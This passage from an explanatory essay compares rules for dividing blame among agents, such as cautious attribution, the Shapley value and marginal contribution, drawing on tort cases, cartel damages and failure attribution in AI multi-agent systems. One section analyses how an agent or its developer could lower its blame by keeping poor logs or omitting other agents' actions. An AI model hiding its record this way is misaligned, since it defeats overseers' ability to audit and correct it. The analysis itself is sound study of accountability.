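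An auditor who treated the estimates as true typically assigned agents more blame than the Shapley value would with full knowledge, and the excess grew with the error in the estimates. The cautious Shapley value never assigned any agent more than that full-knowledge amount, but it assigned less blame as the error grew. The method that only keeps the total blame from being too high assigned more than the cautious one, but it over-blamed some agents.

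The cautious versions of max-efficient rationality and marginal contribution assigned no blame, even when the errors were small. This may be because of how they are calculated. Cautious marginal contribution takes the worst plausible result with an agent at its best and subtracts the best plausible result of what the team actually did. If each of these could be off by 15 in either direction, the calculation lowers every score by 30, so agents whose separate contributions are small are the first to lose all their blame. In the software case, the coding agent would be left with 30 and the reviewing agent with zero.

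Cautious average participation stayed closest to the scores it would have assigned with full knowledge, although the cautious Shapley value assigned more blame in total. This closeness only partly recommends a rule, because one that assigns little blame can't lose much of it when the evidence is uncertain. Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that a rule that blames nobody is perfectly robust to uncertainty.

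### Cautious attribution in newer AI systems

These experiments used small simulations in which the auditor could list every action. For systems built on language models, the evidence is usually a long written log, and developers often ask another language model to identify which agent caused the failure. *VerifyMAS* (2026) describes one such tool. Under its instructions, the model should name an agent only on "clear or reasonably strong evidence" that it contributed to the failure, and otherwise return an empty list. It should also leave out agents that merely followed a faulty agent's instructions. This wording resembles a standard of proof, but it doesn't guarantee any particular error rate.

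*Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (Feng, Sui and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that returns a range of consecutive steps in a failed run instead of one step. The method scores how likely a stretch of steps is to contain the decisive error, defined as the earliest one from which the system can't recover. It extends one stretch backwards from the end of the run until the score would pass a threshold, extends another forwards from the beginning in the same way, and returns the overlap. The threshold comes from failed runs in which the decisive error is already known. If new runs resemble those, the range is guaranteed to contain the decisive error at least as often as the user asked for, say in 90% of failures.

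Feng and colleagues use these ranges to restart a system from a point before its error, but an auditor could use them to assign blame cautiously, by blaming an agent only if it took every step in the range. The auditor would then blame an innocent agent only when the range misses the error, which happens in at most 10% of failures. But if a single agent took every step in the range in only 30% of failures, up to a third of the agents blamed could be innocent. The method also assumes one decisive error, so it cannot represent a loss that two agents could have avoided only by acting together.

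Even complete evidence may not settle who was at fault. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that failures often have several plausible explanations and no single root cause. When Chen and colleagues had experts label failed runs independently, agreement was 0.72 for the responsible component and 0.64 for the decisive step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. This disagreement complicates Blackstone consistency, which compares the blame an agent receives with the blame it would receive under full knowledge. If experts with the same full record disagree, an auditor who wants to be safe has to use the lowest of their figures, and so assigns even less blame.

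The uncertainty grows when an auditor assesses one particular failure. *Forward-Looking and Backward-Looking Responsibility Attribution in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, 2023) distinguishes responsibility for what is expected to happen from responsibility for what did happen. The 2021 rules are forward-looking. For a single past failure, the auditor must also work out what would have happened that time if an agent had acted differently, and even perfect knowledge of the probabilities isn't enough to determine this fully.

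Suppose an agent released a change without testing it. Untested changes fail half the time, and this one failed. Tested changes work 90% of the time. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) includes a formula for the lowest possible chance that the alternative would have worked, for cases where the two choices can't lead to the same state:

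(0.9 − (1 − 0.5)) / 0.5 = 0.8

The reason is that tested changes fail in only 10% of all circumstances. At worst, all of these fall within the 50% in which an untested change fails, so testing would not prevent a fifth of those failures. A cautious auditor could then say that testing had at least an 80% chance of preventing this failure. If the auditor knows only that a tested change succeeds with probability at least 0.8 and an untested one fails with probability at least 0.4, the guaranteed minimum drops to 50%. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses bounds of this kind to choose policies that do well in the worst case. Neither paper proposes a rule for blame, but a Blackstone-consistent rule for single failures would need the lower end of such a range.

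### When caution weakens the reason to take care

Caution may weaken the incentive to behave well, as Appendix F.2 suggests, but this depends on how the uncertainty arises. If caution means a flat deduction of 30 from every score, the coding agent's marginal penalty stays at one, but the reviewing agent, whose score is already zero, cannot lower its penalty by taking more care.

Uncertainty can also come and go with the records. Suppose careless conduct deserves blame of 10 and careful conduct deserves none. The record is unclear with probability u if the agent was careless and v if it was careful, and the auditor assigns x whenever the record is unclear. A careless agent expects blame of 10(1 − u) + xu, and a careful one expects xv. By taking care, the agent saves

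10(1 − u) + x(u − v)

A cautious auditor sets x at 0, and a harsh one sets it at 10. If records are unclear 40% of the time regardless of what the agent did, u and v are equal, so x drops out of the difference in expected blame between careless and careful agents. That difference is 6 under either policy, and the harsh policy only adds 4 to every agent's expected blame. In this case, caution protects innocent agents without weakening the incentive to take care.

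If carelessness makes the record harder to read, the cautious policy weakens the incentive to take care. With u at 0.4 and v at 0.1, care reduces the expected penalty by 6 under the cautious policy and by 9 under the harsh one. But care can also make the record harder to read. An agent that consults several others before acting, for example, may be more careful but leave a more confusing record. With u at 0.1 and v at 0.4, care reduces the expected penalty by 9 under the cautious policy and by 6 under the harsh one, because the harsh policy often punishes careful agents. The trade-off in the appendix therefore exists only when careless conduct is more likely than careful conduct to leave an unclear record.

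### The incentive to keep poor records

An agent, or the company that runs it, may be able to choose how clear the record is. If uncertainty can only lower blame, a careless agent gains by keeping poor records. Triantafyllou and colleagues do not discuss this, but it follows from how the cautious rules work. In the example, a careless agent gets blame of 10 with complete logs and none without logs. A careful agent gets no blame either way, so it has no reason to keep logs if logging takes any effort or money. If neither agent keeps logs, neither is blamed, and taking care no longer reduces an agent's blame.

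An agent may also gain from gaps in another agent's record. In the case with two accounts, the coding agent's cautious score was 35 because the reviewing agent might have done a worse job than account A suggests. Better logs of the review could have ruled that out and raised the coding agent's score to 70. A developer that controls the shared log therefore has some reason to leave out other agents' actions as well as its own agent's.

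*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022), by the same researchers, addresses another way for an agent to lower its score. It examines a measure by Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern that gives an agent less responsibility when more actions would have had to change to prevent the outcome. In one example, an assassin who poisons someone's water has a responsibility of 1 if its policy was to do so at one particular moment, but only 1/2 if its policy was to do so at every opportunity, because preventing the death would then have meant changing two actions. The paper proposes a measure that gives 1 in both cases. The example involves no uncertainty, but it shows that a worse policy can earn a lower score under an established measure.

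Chen and colleagues provide some evidence of how much a poor record can reduce the accuracy of attribution. When they gave their attribution method only the agents' outputs, without the inputs or information about the system, its accuracy dropped from 66% to 54% for the responsible component and from 30% to 17% for the decisive step. They also examined 184 failures from an older collection that recorded only outputs, and found that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of them. Nobody in these tests was trying to avoid blame, so a company that chose what to leave out might hide more. Because the tested methods had to name a culprit, a poor record leads them to blame the wrong agent, whereas a cautious rule would leave the blame unassigned.

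Supporters of cautious rules reply that the rules can require records and count any gap against whoever should have kept them. In the example, the auditor would assign 10 to an agent that was responsible for its own log and didn't keep one. A careless agent would gain nothing by deleting its log, and a careful agent would keep one as long as it cost less than 10. Legal duties to disclose evidence rest on similar reasoning. The gap should count only against the party that controlled the record, because a reviewing agent can't control whether the coding agent keeps its logs.

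This solution doesn't fully satisfy Blackstone consistency. A careful agent that lost its log in a disk failure would get blame of 10, although an auditor with full knowledge would assign it none. The auditor could instead penalise poor record-keeping as a separate fault. But to remove the incentive to keep poor records, the penalty would have to be at least as large as the blame a missing log could hide, so the unlucky agent would be penalised just as much. Backup copies and logs held by a third party would make such accidents rarer. They would also reduce uncertainty, so a cautious rule would leave less blame unassigned.

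## The case for assigning the whole loss and no more

Cautious rules leave part of a loss unassigned, but somebody still has to bear it. If the agents that caused a loss of 100 are held responsible for only 65, the victim bears the other 35 unless an insurer or the state covers it. One school of thought therefore holds that blame should add up to exactly the loss. Under marginal contribution, it can add up to more.

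The total assigned matters most when one wrongdoer has already paid. Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect the full damages from any one of several defendants, who may then claim contributions from the others. Suppose three firms cause a loss of 90, one of them pays it, and a cautious rule assigns 20 to each firm. The firm that paid recovers 40 from the other two and bears the remaining 50, only because the victim chose to sue it.

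Unassigned blame can also hide causes. Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that a rule must assign blame to have any explanatory power. On their graph with four agents, marginal contribution and average participation assign little or no blame when the agents must act together, while the Shapley value always assigns the whole loss. If the team needs all four agents, each gets a quarter. If the threshold is 7, the Shapley value assigns 7/12 of the loss to the agent with weight 4, 1/4 to the agent with weight 3 and 1/12 to each of the others.

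### Three conditions that leave one rule

Many rules assign the whole loss. The argument for choosing the Shapley value among them rests on a theorem that it is the only rule that satisfies a particular set of three conditions. The game theorist Peyton Young proved the theorem in 1985, and Triantafyllou and colleagues proved it again for their model.

The first condition is full allocation: the agents' blame adds up to Δ. The second is symmetry, which requires equal blame for agents that made an equal difference. Agents i and j count as equal if swapping one for the other never matters, so that

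Δ_{S with i} = Δ_{S with j} for every group S that contains neither

The third condition is contribution monotonicity. An agent's contribution to a group is the amount by which the group's repairable loss grows when the agent joins. If an agent contributes at least as much to every group in one case as in another, its blame must be at least as large in the first case. An agent whose contributions are the same in two cases therefore gets the same blame in both, whatever else differs.

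The software case shows why these conditions allow only one division of the loss. The coding agent contributes 60 on its own and 80 when it joins the reviewing agent. Imagine a second case in which both agents make these contributions, so the total loss is 140. By symmetry and full allocation, each must get 70. The coding agent's contributions are the same in both cases, so it must also get 70 in the software case. Full allocation then leaves 30 for the reviewing agent.

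The proof for larger teams takes more steps. Triantafyllou and colleagues rely on a version of the theorem for games in which a larger group can always repair at least as much as a smaller one. The theorem doesn't need the assumption that agents that made no difference get zero blame, because the Shapley value already assigns them zero.

Other rules fail at least one condition. Splitting the loss equally satisfies the first two but not the third, since a bystander's blame grows when others do more damage. The Banzhaf index, a measure of voting power, satisfies only the last two. It averages an agent's contributions with equal weight on every group, and the total blame can exceed the loss. On the graph with a threshold of 7, it assigns one and a quarter times the loss.

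The third condition is the easiest to dispute. It makes blame depend only on what each agent could have changed, so under a rule that satisfies it, blame cannot depend on who ran a stop sign. Someone who thinks breaking a duty deserves extra blame has a reason to reject both the condition and the theorem.

### Dividing the blame of a group

In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) use the Shapley value to divide blame that seems to belong to a group. In their example, 100 fishermen share a lake, and the fish will die out if at least 10 of them overfish. Each expects at least 10 others to overfish, so they all do. The group clearly destroyed its stock, though no fisherman could have changed much alone.

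What they divide is the group's degree of blameworthiness, a number between 0 and 1. It depends on how much less likely the outcome would have been if the group had coordinated, and on what coordination would have cost:

blameworthiness = fall in probability × (N − extra cost) / N

N determines how heavily the cost counts. The group's score is the highest that any feasible alternative gives. Fishermen with no common language could hardly have coordinated, so their group has a low score. The Shapley value then divides the whole group's score among its members.

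In a second example, a bill needs four votes from a committee of seven. One member votes no and the bill fails. She believed each of the others had a 60% chance of voting yes, and that members could raise these chances by applying social pressure, at some cost. Given her beliefs, the group's blameworthiness is about 0.39 and her own is about 0.07. A member with the same beliefs who voted yes still has a blameworthiness of about 0.02, because she could have put pressure on the others.

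Friedenberg and Halpern assign the group's whole score, but that score is only 0.39 for a bill that certainly failed, because they allow for the cost and uncertain effect of coordination before dividing it. A rule can therefore satisfy full allocation and still be lenient if the total it starts from is too low.

"Assigning Too Little Blame" also discusses a philosophical objection to full allocation. David Cooper argued in 1968 that a group's responsibility cannot always be divided among its members, and compared it to the flavour of a stew. The flavour comes from how the ingredients combine, and no ingredient accounts for a definite part of it. On this view, each fisherman's Shapley share is a convention rather than a fact about what he did. A court that has to divide a bill may accept a convention, but an investigator looking for causes has less reason to.

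### Dividing damages in court

Courts need a way to divide damages when the but-for test fails. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, examine cases in which the harm would have happened even without one or more of the wrongdoers. They ask how much harm each group of wrongdoers would have done if everyone else had acted lawfully, and they propose the Shapley value as a benchmark for dividing the damages owed to the victim. The shares below follow from the facts of four of their examples.

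| Case | Facts | Liable under the but-for test | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fires | Two campfires merge and burn down a lodge; either would have been enough | Nobody | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Parked car | Three people lean on a car and it rolls off a mountain; any two would have been enough | Nobody | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Bridge | Three people leave loads of 6, 3 and 3; a load of 6 is enough to bring the bridge down under a train | Nobody | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
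| Fish pond | Three firms discharge 50, 30 and 30 units of poison; anything above 75 kills the fish | The firm that discharged 50 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* already treats both campers as causes of the fire, although neither fire was necessary. Lawyers often reach this result with the NESS test, under which an act is a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of acts that was sufficient for the harm. The test identifies all three people at the bridge as causes but doesn't determine how much each should pay. The Shapley value determines each share, and under it the person with the heaviest load pays four times as much as either of the others.

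Ferey and Dehez start from the harm a group would have done alone, while Δ_S measures the loss a group could have avoided. Both give the same Shapley shares if acting lawfully is the same as acting as well as possible. In the software case, the coding agent's faults alone would have caused a loss of 80, the reviewing agent's alone 40, and both together 100. The coding agent's share is the average of the 80 it would have caused alone and the 60 its faults add to the reviewing agent's 40, which is again 70.

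Their other article, *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, deals with harm that builds up in sequence. Suppose a careless driver injures a pedestrian and causes harm of 30. A second driver then hits the pedestrian, who is still lying in the road, and adds 60. A careless surgeon adds another 30. Each later injury would not have happened without all the earlier ones. The Shapley value splits each injury equally between the person who inflicted it and everyone who came before:

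| Injury | First driver | Second driver | Surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|
| First collision, 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Second collision, 60 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Surgery, 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total, 120 | 70 | 40 | 10 |

The first step of the Restatement's two-step procedure determines which entries in the table are zero. The second step gives the shares in the table if everyone is equally responsible, and a weighted Shapley value if not. Friedenberg and Halpern note that the results seem to fit some earlier court decisions well.

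Stefan Napel and Dominik Welter apply the same idea to price-fixing in *Simple Voting Games and Cartel Damage Proportioning* (2021). Under European Union law, a cartel member that has compensated a victim can claim contributions from the other members according to their relative responsibility for the harm. The members therefore have to divide the overcharge, the amount by which the cartel raised the price. In principle, an economic model can predict the price that a cartel of only some of the members would have charged, and the Shapley value then averages how much each firm's membership added. Such models are hard to fit to real markets, so Napel and Welter propose a simpler version based only on whether each smaller cartel could have raised prices significantly. In their simulations, this version reflected the firms' responsibility better than dividing the damages by market share.

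### Dividing responsibility for a crash

Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Who is Responsible?*, calculate each driver's "degree of responsibility" for a crash by dividing up the probability of reaching an unsafe state, such as a collision. For each moment of the recorded crash, they calculate the chance of a crash if a given group of drivers had taken the safest action, the others had acted as they really did, and everyone had driven as safely as possible from then on. They add up these chances over all the moments. They then use the Shapley value to determine how much of the reduction in risk each driver could have contributed, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

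Niu and colleagues tested this by recreating three crashes from the US road safety agency's records in a driving simulator. In one, a car hit a pedestrian while a second car drove alongside, and the first car got a score of 1. In another, a car merging onto a highway hit a truck that had stayed in its lane, and the car got 1. In the third, a car making a U-turn collided with a motorcycle. Each got 0.5, and a third vehicle got zero.

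The car could have avoided the last crash by waiting for the motorcycle to pass, so an insurer might put most of the blame on the car. But the method ignores traffic law, as Niu and colleagues acknowledge. The rescaling is also questionable, because the drivers' scores would add up to 1 even if their choices had made only a small difference to the risk and the rest had been bad luck. Full allocation here means assigning all of the responsibility the drivers bear, however little that is.

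### An improvement that raises an agent's blame

A rule can assign the whole loss and still penalise an agent for doing better. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no rule satisfies full allocation, symmetry, zero blame for agents that made no difference, and performance monotonicity all at once. One small example is enough to prove it. Two agents each choose 0, 1 or 2 at the same moment, and the team earns the following reward:

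| | Agent 2 chooses 0 | Agent 2 chooses 1 | Agent 2 chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 2 |
| Agent 1 chooses 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Agent 1 chooses 2 | 2 | 0.9 | 2 |

Suppose both agents choose 0. The team earns nothing, so the loss is 2. Either agent alone could have avoided the whole loss by choosing 2. The agents are therefore equal, so any rule that satisfies symmetry and full allocation assigns each of them a blame of 1.

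Now suppose agent 1 chooses 1 while agent 2 still chooses 0. The team earns 0.9, and the loss falls to 1.1. Agent 2 can no longer make a difference, because the reward is 0.9 whatever it does if agent 1 chooses 1, and already 2 if agent 1 chooses 2. Agent 2 must therefore get zero blame, so full allocation puts the whole 1.1 on agent 1. Agent 1 has improved the result, yet its blame has risen from 1 to 1.1, which breaks performance monotonicity.

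| Rule | Blame of agent 1 when it chooses 0 | Blame of agent 1 when it chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1 | 1.1 |
| Marginal contribution | 2 | 1.1 |
| Average participation | 1 | 0.73 |

Under marginal contribution, agent 1's blame falls by 0.9, the amount of the improvement. It also falls under average participation, because that rule never assigns the whole loss once agent 2 stops mattering.

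The reason for the increase is easiest to see by rearranging the Shapley formula for two agents:

blame of i = ½ × [C − J(actual conduct) − J(i as it was, partner at its best)]

C doesn't depend on what agent i did, so agent i's conduct affects its blame only through two results: what the team achieved, and what it could have achieved if the partner had done its best alongside that conduct. When agent 1 moves from 0 to 1, the first result rises from 0 to 0.9, but the second falls from 2 to 0.9. Their sum falls from 2 to 1.8, so agent 1's blame rises by half that fall, or 0.1.

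Under the formula, the coding agent gets credit for only half the improvement when it corrects a fault that the reviewing agent could have caught, because the actual result improves but the result with a perfect reviewer stays the same. The coding agent's blame would rise only if a change harmed the result with a perfect reviewer by more than it helped the actual result.

One could defend the extra blame that the Shapley value assigns to agent 1 on the grounds that, by choosing 1, it made sure the team could not earn 2 even if agent 2 chose well. That lost opportunity matters if agent 2 might do better next time. But if agent 2 will choose 0 whatever happens, agent 1 gave up nothing by choosing 1, and the rule discourages an agent from choosing the best response to a bad partner.

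Anyone who accepts the proof has to give up at least one of the requirements. Splitting the loss equally meets all of them except the one that agents that made no difference get no blame. Its marginal penalty is 1/n in a team of n agents. This weakness is related to Bengt Holmström's theorem about teams that share out everything they produce. Blaming each agent for its marginal contribution meets every requirement except the one that the blame must add up to the whole loss.

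### An overseer with the wrong incentive

Triantafyllou and colleagues also found the problem in a simulation where two agents jointly steer one character across a grid. The character earns a reward at its destination, but some squares carry heavy penalties. The first agent chooses the moves but sometimes misjudges which squares those are. The second can overrule it, and the character then makes the best available move, but the team loses a small amount, 0.05.

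The overseer used a model of the first agent to learn when to intervene, and the experiment varied the model's accuracy. The overseer did the best it could for the team when the model was correct, so a rule that rewards good performance should have blamed it least then. Marginal contribution and average participation did, but the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index, which are the same for two agents, did not.

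The formula suggests that this happens because the Shapley value counts an intervention's results with both a flawed partner and a perfect one. An intervention incurs a penalty of 0.05 even if the first agent was about to make the right move, so interventions that help with a flawed partner are wasted with a perfect one. An overseer that tried to minimise its Shapley blame would, if anything, intervene too little. An AI system that monitors another for mistakes is in a similar position, since its checks use resources and would be unnecessary if the other system made no mistakes.

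### Blame that serves other purposes

Assigning the whole loss therefore does not guarantee good incentives. Defenders reply that attribution is also used for explanation and compensation. Ferey and Dehez explicitly distinguish their approach from economic models of incentives and deterrence. They look at a case after the harm has occurred, when the court can no longer affect how careful anyone was and only needs a reasonable way to divide the loss. Friedenberg and Halpern similarly observe that the law considers more than blameworthiness when it imposes penalties.

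This reply works well if different numbers can serve different purposes. The company in the software case could report shares of 70 and 30 in its account of what went wrong, but base the agents' penalties on marginal contribution. The reply is less convincing for damages, where the defendants' payments both compensate the victim and deter future wrongdoers. A firm that knows how courts divide damages will consider its expected share when it decides how careful to be. The court could divide the damages by the Shapley value and leave deterrence to a separate fine, but then the firms would together pay more than the loss.

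Even as an explanation of a loss, Shapley shares are incomplete, because they don't show how many agents an engineer must correct to prevent a repeat. Two agents get half each if correcting either one would have prevented the loss, and also if preventing it required correcting both. The shares are calculated from the repairable loss of each group, which differs between the two cases, so an engineer should keep those figures as well as the shares.

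## The case for charging each agent with the full effect of its conduct

A rule that divides a loss exactly among the agents may give each of them only part of the incentive to prevent it. Some economists therefore argue that each agent should face a marginal penalty of one, so that an agent whose carelessness adds 10 to the loss pays 10 more, even if the total charges then exceed the loss.

### Why exact shares weaken incentives

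Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied teams whose members share what they produce. His theorem works equally well for a shared loss. Suppose n agents each spend x_i on care, and the loss L depends on everyone's care. The auditor can see only the loss, so agent i's charge, s_i(L), can't depend on anything else. Exact sharing requires

s_1(L) + … + s_n(L) = L for every L

At the best level of care, one more dollar of care by any agent would reduce the loss by one dollar. But agent i minimises x_i + s_i(L), so it stops adding care when one more dollar of care would reduce its own charge by one dollar. It stops at the best level only if its charge falls by a dollar for each dollar the loss falls, or s_i′(L) = 1. If this holds for all n agents, the rates s_i′(L) add up to n. Differentiating the equation above shows that exact sharing makes them add up to 1, so with two or more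 agents it rules out the best level of care.

This argument requires charges to change smoothly with the loss. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) gives a longer proof that also covers charges that jump. Suppose everyone takes the best level of care, and one agent considers cutting back just enough to raise the loss by a small amount e. The agent would save about e, because a dollar of care prevents about a dollar of loss near the best level. Its charge must rise by at least that much to deter it. The auditor can't tell who cut back, so every agent's charge must rise by about e. With n agents, total charges must rise by about n times e, although the loss rises by only e.

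The simplest exact rule splits the loss equally, so each agent's marginal penalty is 1/n and shrinks as the team grows. In the earlier one-agent example, a marginal penalty of a tenth raised the total cost of care and harm from 5.61 to 12.30, and other people bore most of it. If ten such agents split their total harm equally, they take just as little care, but they bear the cost themselves. Each pays 12.30, but would pay only 5.61 if all ten took as much care as an agent charged for all the harm it causes. No agent will take that much care on its own, because nine tenths of the benefit would go to the others. In a team of 100, nobody takes any care and each agent pays 100.

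The theorem covers only rules that depend solely on the total loss. The Shapley value also depends on what each agent could have changed. If all the other agents are at their best, it assigns the whole loss to the one that is not, and that agent's marginal penalty is one. In the software case, the coding agent's marginal penalty can fall to a half only because the reviewing agent is careless too.

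### An outsider who lets the total vary

Holmström's remedy is to bring in an outsider, such as an owner or a regulator, and to stop requiring that the total charges equal the loss. In one version, every agent pays the whole loss and the outsider keeps the excess. Each agent's penalty then rises by one unit for each additional unit of loss, however large the team.

Charging each agent the whole loss need not make the agents pay more than the loss on average. Suppose two agents would cause a total expected loss of 2 if both took the best level of care. The outsider gives each of them 1 in advance and later charges each the whole loss. With the best level of care, the agents together expect to pay 4 and receive 2, so their net payment equals the expected loss. If the loss turns out to be 10, they pay 18 net of the advances. If there is no loss, they keep the advances and the outsider has paid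 2. Like the fixed credit discussed earlier, the advance leaves the marginal penalty at one.

Border describes a cruder rule, in which each member of a team receives a fixed bonus only if output reaches a target. The equivalent for a loss is a fixed penalty on every agent whenever the loss is larger than it would be if everyone took proper care. If the penalty is larger than the cost of care, no agent gains by being the only careless one. But an agent that expects a colleague to be careless expects to pay the penalty anyway, so it has no reason to take care. The rule also assumes that conduct fully determines the result, so if luck plays a part, careful teams will sometimes pay the penalty.

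Holmström argues that the need for an outsider helps explain why firms exist. A partnership that divides all its output among its members can't use such penalties, so a firm whose owners are partly separate from its workers has an advantage.

### Marginal contribution as a penalty

Marginal contribution also has a marginal penalty of one, as the software case showed, but the charges are smaller than if every agent were charged the whole loss. The auditor has to know more, however, because the blame depends on what each agent could have achieved.

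If each agent is blamed for the full effect of its conduct and pays accordingly, an agent that reduces the total cost of care and loss gains the full amount of the reduction. No agent then has a reason to depart from the best joint plan. However, the agents may also get stuck in a bad plan that no single agent can improve.

The graph with four agents, who all stay on the upper level, illustrates both this problem and the risk of over-blaming. Suppose the loss is 90 and an agent would have to spend 20 to move to the lower level. If one agent on the lower level is enough to prevent the loss, each of the four is blamed for 90, and the charges total 360. The overcharge does little harm to incentives here, because any agent would rather spend 20 than be charged 90, and once one has moved, the others owe nothing and have no reason to move. The agents pay 360 only if they all fail to act, perhaps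 because each expected another to do so.

If any two of the four agents could prevent the loss of 90 by moving together, none of them owes anything when all four stay where they are, because no agent could have prevented the loss alone. Moving alone would cost an agent 20 and prevent nothing, so nobody moves, although two agents could prevent the loss for 40. If one agent were already moving, another would gain by joining it, because its move would save it a charge of 90. The right marginal penalty therefore doesn't help the agents start cooperating.

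The Banzhaf index, which Triantafyllou and colleagues also tested, can assign more total blame than the loss even when no agent could have helped alone. Suppose any two of four equal agents could have prevented the loss. An agent then makes the difference when exactly one of the other three has switched, which is true of 3 of the 8 possible groups of other agents. Each agent is therefore blamed for 3/8 of the loss, and the total is 1.5 times the loss. If any single agent would have been enough, the total is half the loss. The index also doesn't improve incentives in the software case, because it matches the Shapley value for two agents.

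### Two polluters and a river

Under the but-for test, as under marginal contribution, a careless injurer owes at most the harm that proper care on its part would have prevented. Lando and Schweizer examine how this limit affects incentives when there are several injurers. In their main example, two firms can pollute a river in which someone else owns the fish. Each fish is worth one unit, and each firm can avoid polluting at a cost of 49.

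| Fish killed | Firm B pollutes | Firm B takes care |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A pollutes | 100 | 70 |
| Firm A takes care | 70 | 0 |

It is best if both firms take care, which costs 98 in total. If both pollute, each can point out that 70 fish would have died anyway, so each owes only 30. Neither will spend 49 to avoid paying 30, so both go on polluting. But if one firm takes care, the other would owe 70 if it polluted, so it takes care too. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning neither firm gains by changing its conduct alone.

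Steven Shavell proved in 1980 that the efficient equilibrium always exists under the but-for test, and many economists concluded that the test needed no correction. Lando and Schweizer show that an inefficient equilibrium can also exist when the injurers' harms overlap, so that their separate contributions add up to less than the total. This is a serious problem for the view that a marginal penalty of one is enough, because each injurer already pays for exactly the harm it alone could prevent.

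The proposed solution is to make careless injurers together pay at least the harm that their carelessness caused, while careful injurers pay nothing. Each firm can take care for 49 and owe nothing, so in any equilibrium it pays at most 49 in care and damages, and the two firms together pay at most 98. If their damages cover the harm, the total cost of care and harm is also at most 98, which is the lowest possible. Under the Shapley value, for example, each firm would owe 50, so it would rather spend 49 on care.

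This is consistent with Holmström's theorem. A court applying a negligence rule looks at what each firm did, as well as at the harm. If some harm remains when everyone takes care, the victim bears it, so the injurers' payments don't always add up to the loss.

The but-for test can also lead to overcharging. In another of Lando and Schweizer's examples, the harm equals the square of total emissions, and each firm may emit up to 10 units. Firm A emits 15 and firm B emits 25, so the harm is 1,600. It would have been 400 if both had kept to the limit. If A alone had kept to the limit, the harm would have been 1,225, so A owes 375. By the same reasoning, B owes 975. Together they owe 1,350 for the 1,200 of harm that their excess emissions caused. Here each firm's carelessness makes the other's more harmful, and no inefficient equilibrium exists.

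One injurer's mistake can even free another from liability. Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug that would kill the patient, and a nurse carelessly fails to give it. The patient survives but gets worse for lack of treatment. The doctor's mistake made no difference, because the patient never took the drug, and the nurse's mistake saved the patient's life. Under a but-for test that deducts this benefit from the harm, neither owes anything. Lando and Schweizer found no court case like this, but they advise courts to be cautious about deducting such benefits.

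Courts have treated overlapping causes inconsistently. In *Sanders v. American Body Armor and Equipment*, a man wearing a defective bulletproof vest died of two gunshot wounds, either of which would have killed him. A sound vest could have stopped only one of the bullets, yet his family won on appeal against the manufacturer. In *Saunders System Birmingham Co. v. Adams*, a company leased out a car with defective brakes, and the driver hit a pedestrian without ever trying to brake. The court did not hold the company responsible.

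The inefficient equilibrium may be rare in ordinary accidents. If each injurer's carelessness causes harm only occasionally, two careless injurers will seldom harm the same victim at the same time, so each will usually be liable for all the harm it causes. Lando and Schweizer think their model better fits continuing harms such as pollution. They also mention experiments with a similar structure, in which most people began with the choice that corresponds to polluting and moved towards care only as they repeated the game.

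### Raising damages for undetected harm

The multiplier for undetected harm, described earlier, also makes an injurer pay more than the harm in a single case. If q is the probability of detection, the multiplier is 1/q. For a harm of 100 and a q of 0.2, the penalty is 500. The extra 400 covers the four harms that, on average, go undetected for each one detected. Over many cases, the injurer's total payments equal the total harm it causes, so it is not over-blamed.

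In *Mathias v. Accor Economy Lodging*, motel guests sued after bedbugs bit them. The jury awarded each guest $5,000 in compensation and $186,000 in punitive damages. Assuming $5,000 was the true harm, the total of $191,000 per guest would be the right size if about one bitten guest in 38 collected damages.

The formula treats q as fixed, but an injurer may be able to change it. Suppose a firm can lower q from 0.2 to 0.1 by hiding evidence. This saves the firm 10 on average if damages equal the harm of 100, but 50 if the multiplier raises damages to 500. The multiplier therefore gives the firm a stronger reason to conceal harm, unless the court can recognise concealment and raise the multiplier to 10.

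Polinsky and Shavell point out that this reasoning conflicts with American law on punitive damages, which emphasises how reprehensible the conduct was and how wealthy the defendant is. Neither appears in the formula. They also doubt that punitive damages against a corporation do much to punish the employees at fault, since shareholders and customers often bear the cost.

### Charging AI developers for catastrophes in advance

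In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil extends the idea to catastrophes that he argues account for most of the expected harm from AI and after which compensation would not be feasible. The prospect of paying for such a catastrophe therefore does little to deter a developer. Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages for the expected harm from these catastrophes to the damages for smaller accidents.

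Suppose an AI system has a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing a catastrophe that does $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million a year. If the system also has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that a court can deal with, punitive damages of $1 billion per accident would make the developer's expected annual payment equal to the expected annual harm from the catastrophe.

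This charge gives the right incentive only if the same precautions reduce both risks. A developer might prevent small accidents, and so lose the useful warnings they provide, while leaving the risk of a catastrophe almost unchanged. Weil acknowledges this problem and would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective precautions against the smaller harm also tend to reduce the larger risk. The formula should give heavy weight to what he calls the elasticity between the two.

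Suppose a precaution halves the risk of accidents but reduces the risk of a catastrophe by only a tenth. With punitive damages of $1 billion, the precaution saves the developer $5 million a year but prevents only $1 million a year of expected harm from catastrophes. The elasticity is a tenth divided by a half, or 0.2. Multiplying the punitive damages by 0.2 reduces them to $200 million, and the precaution then saves the developer $1 million a year, which equals the expected harm it prevents from catastrophes. However, a court would have to estimate how a safety measure affects a disaster that has never happened, and a precaution that reduced only the risk of a catastrophe would still save the developer nothing.

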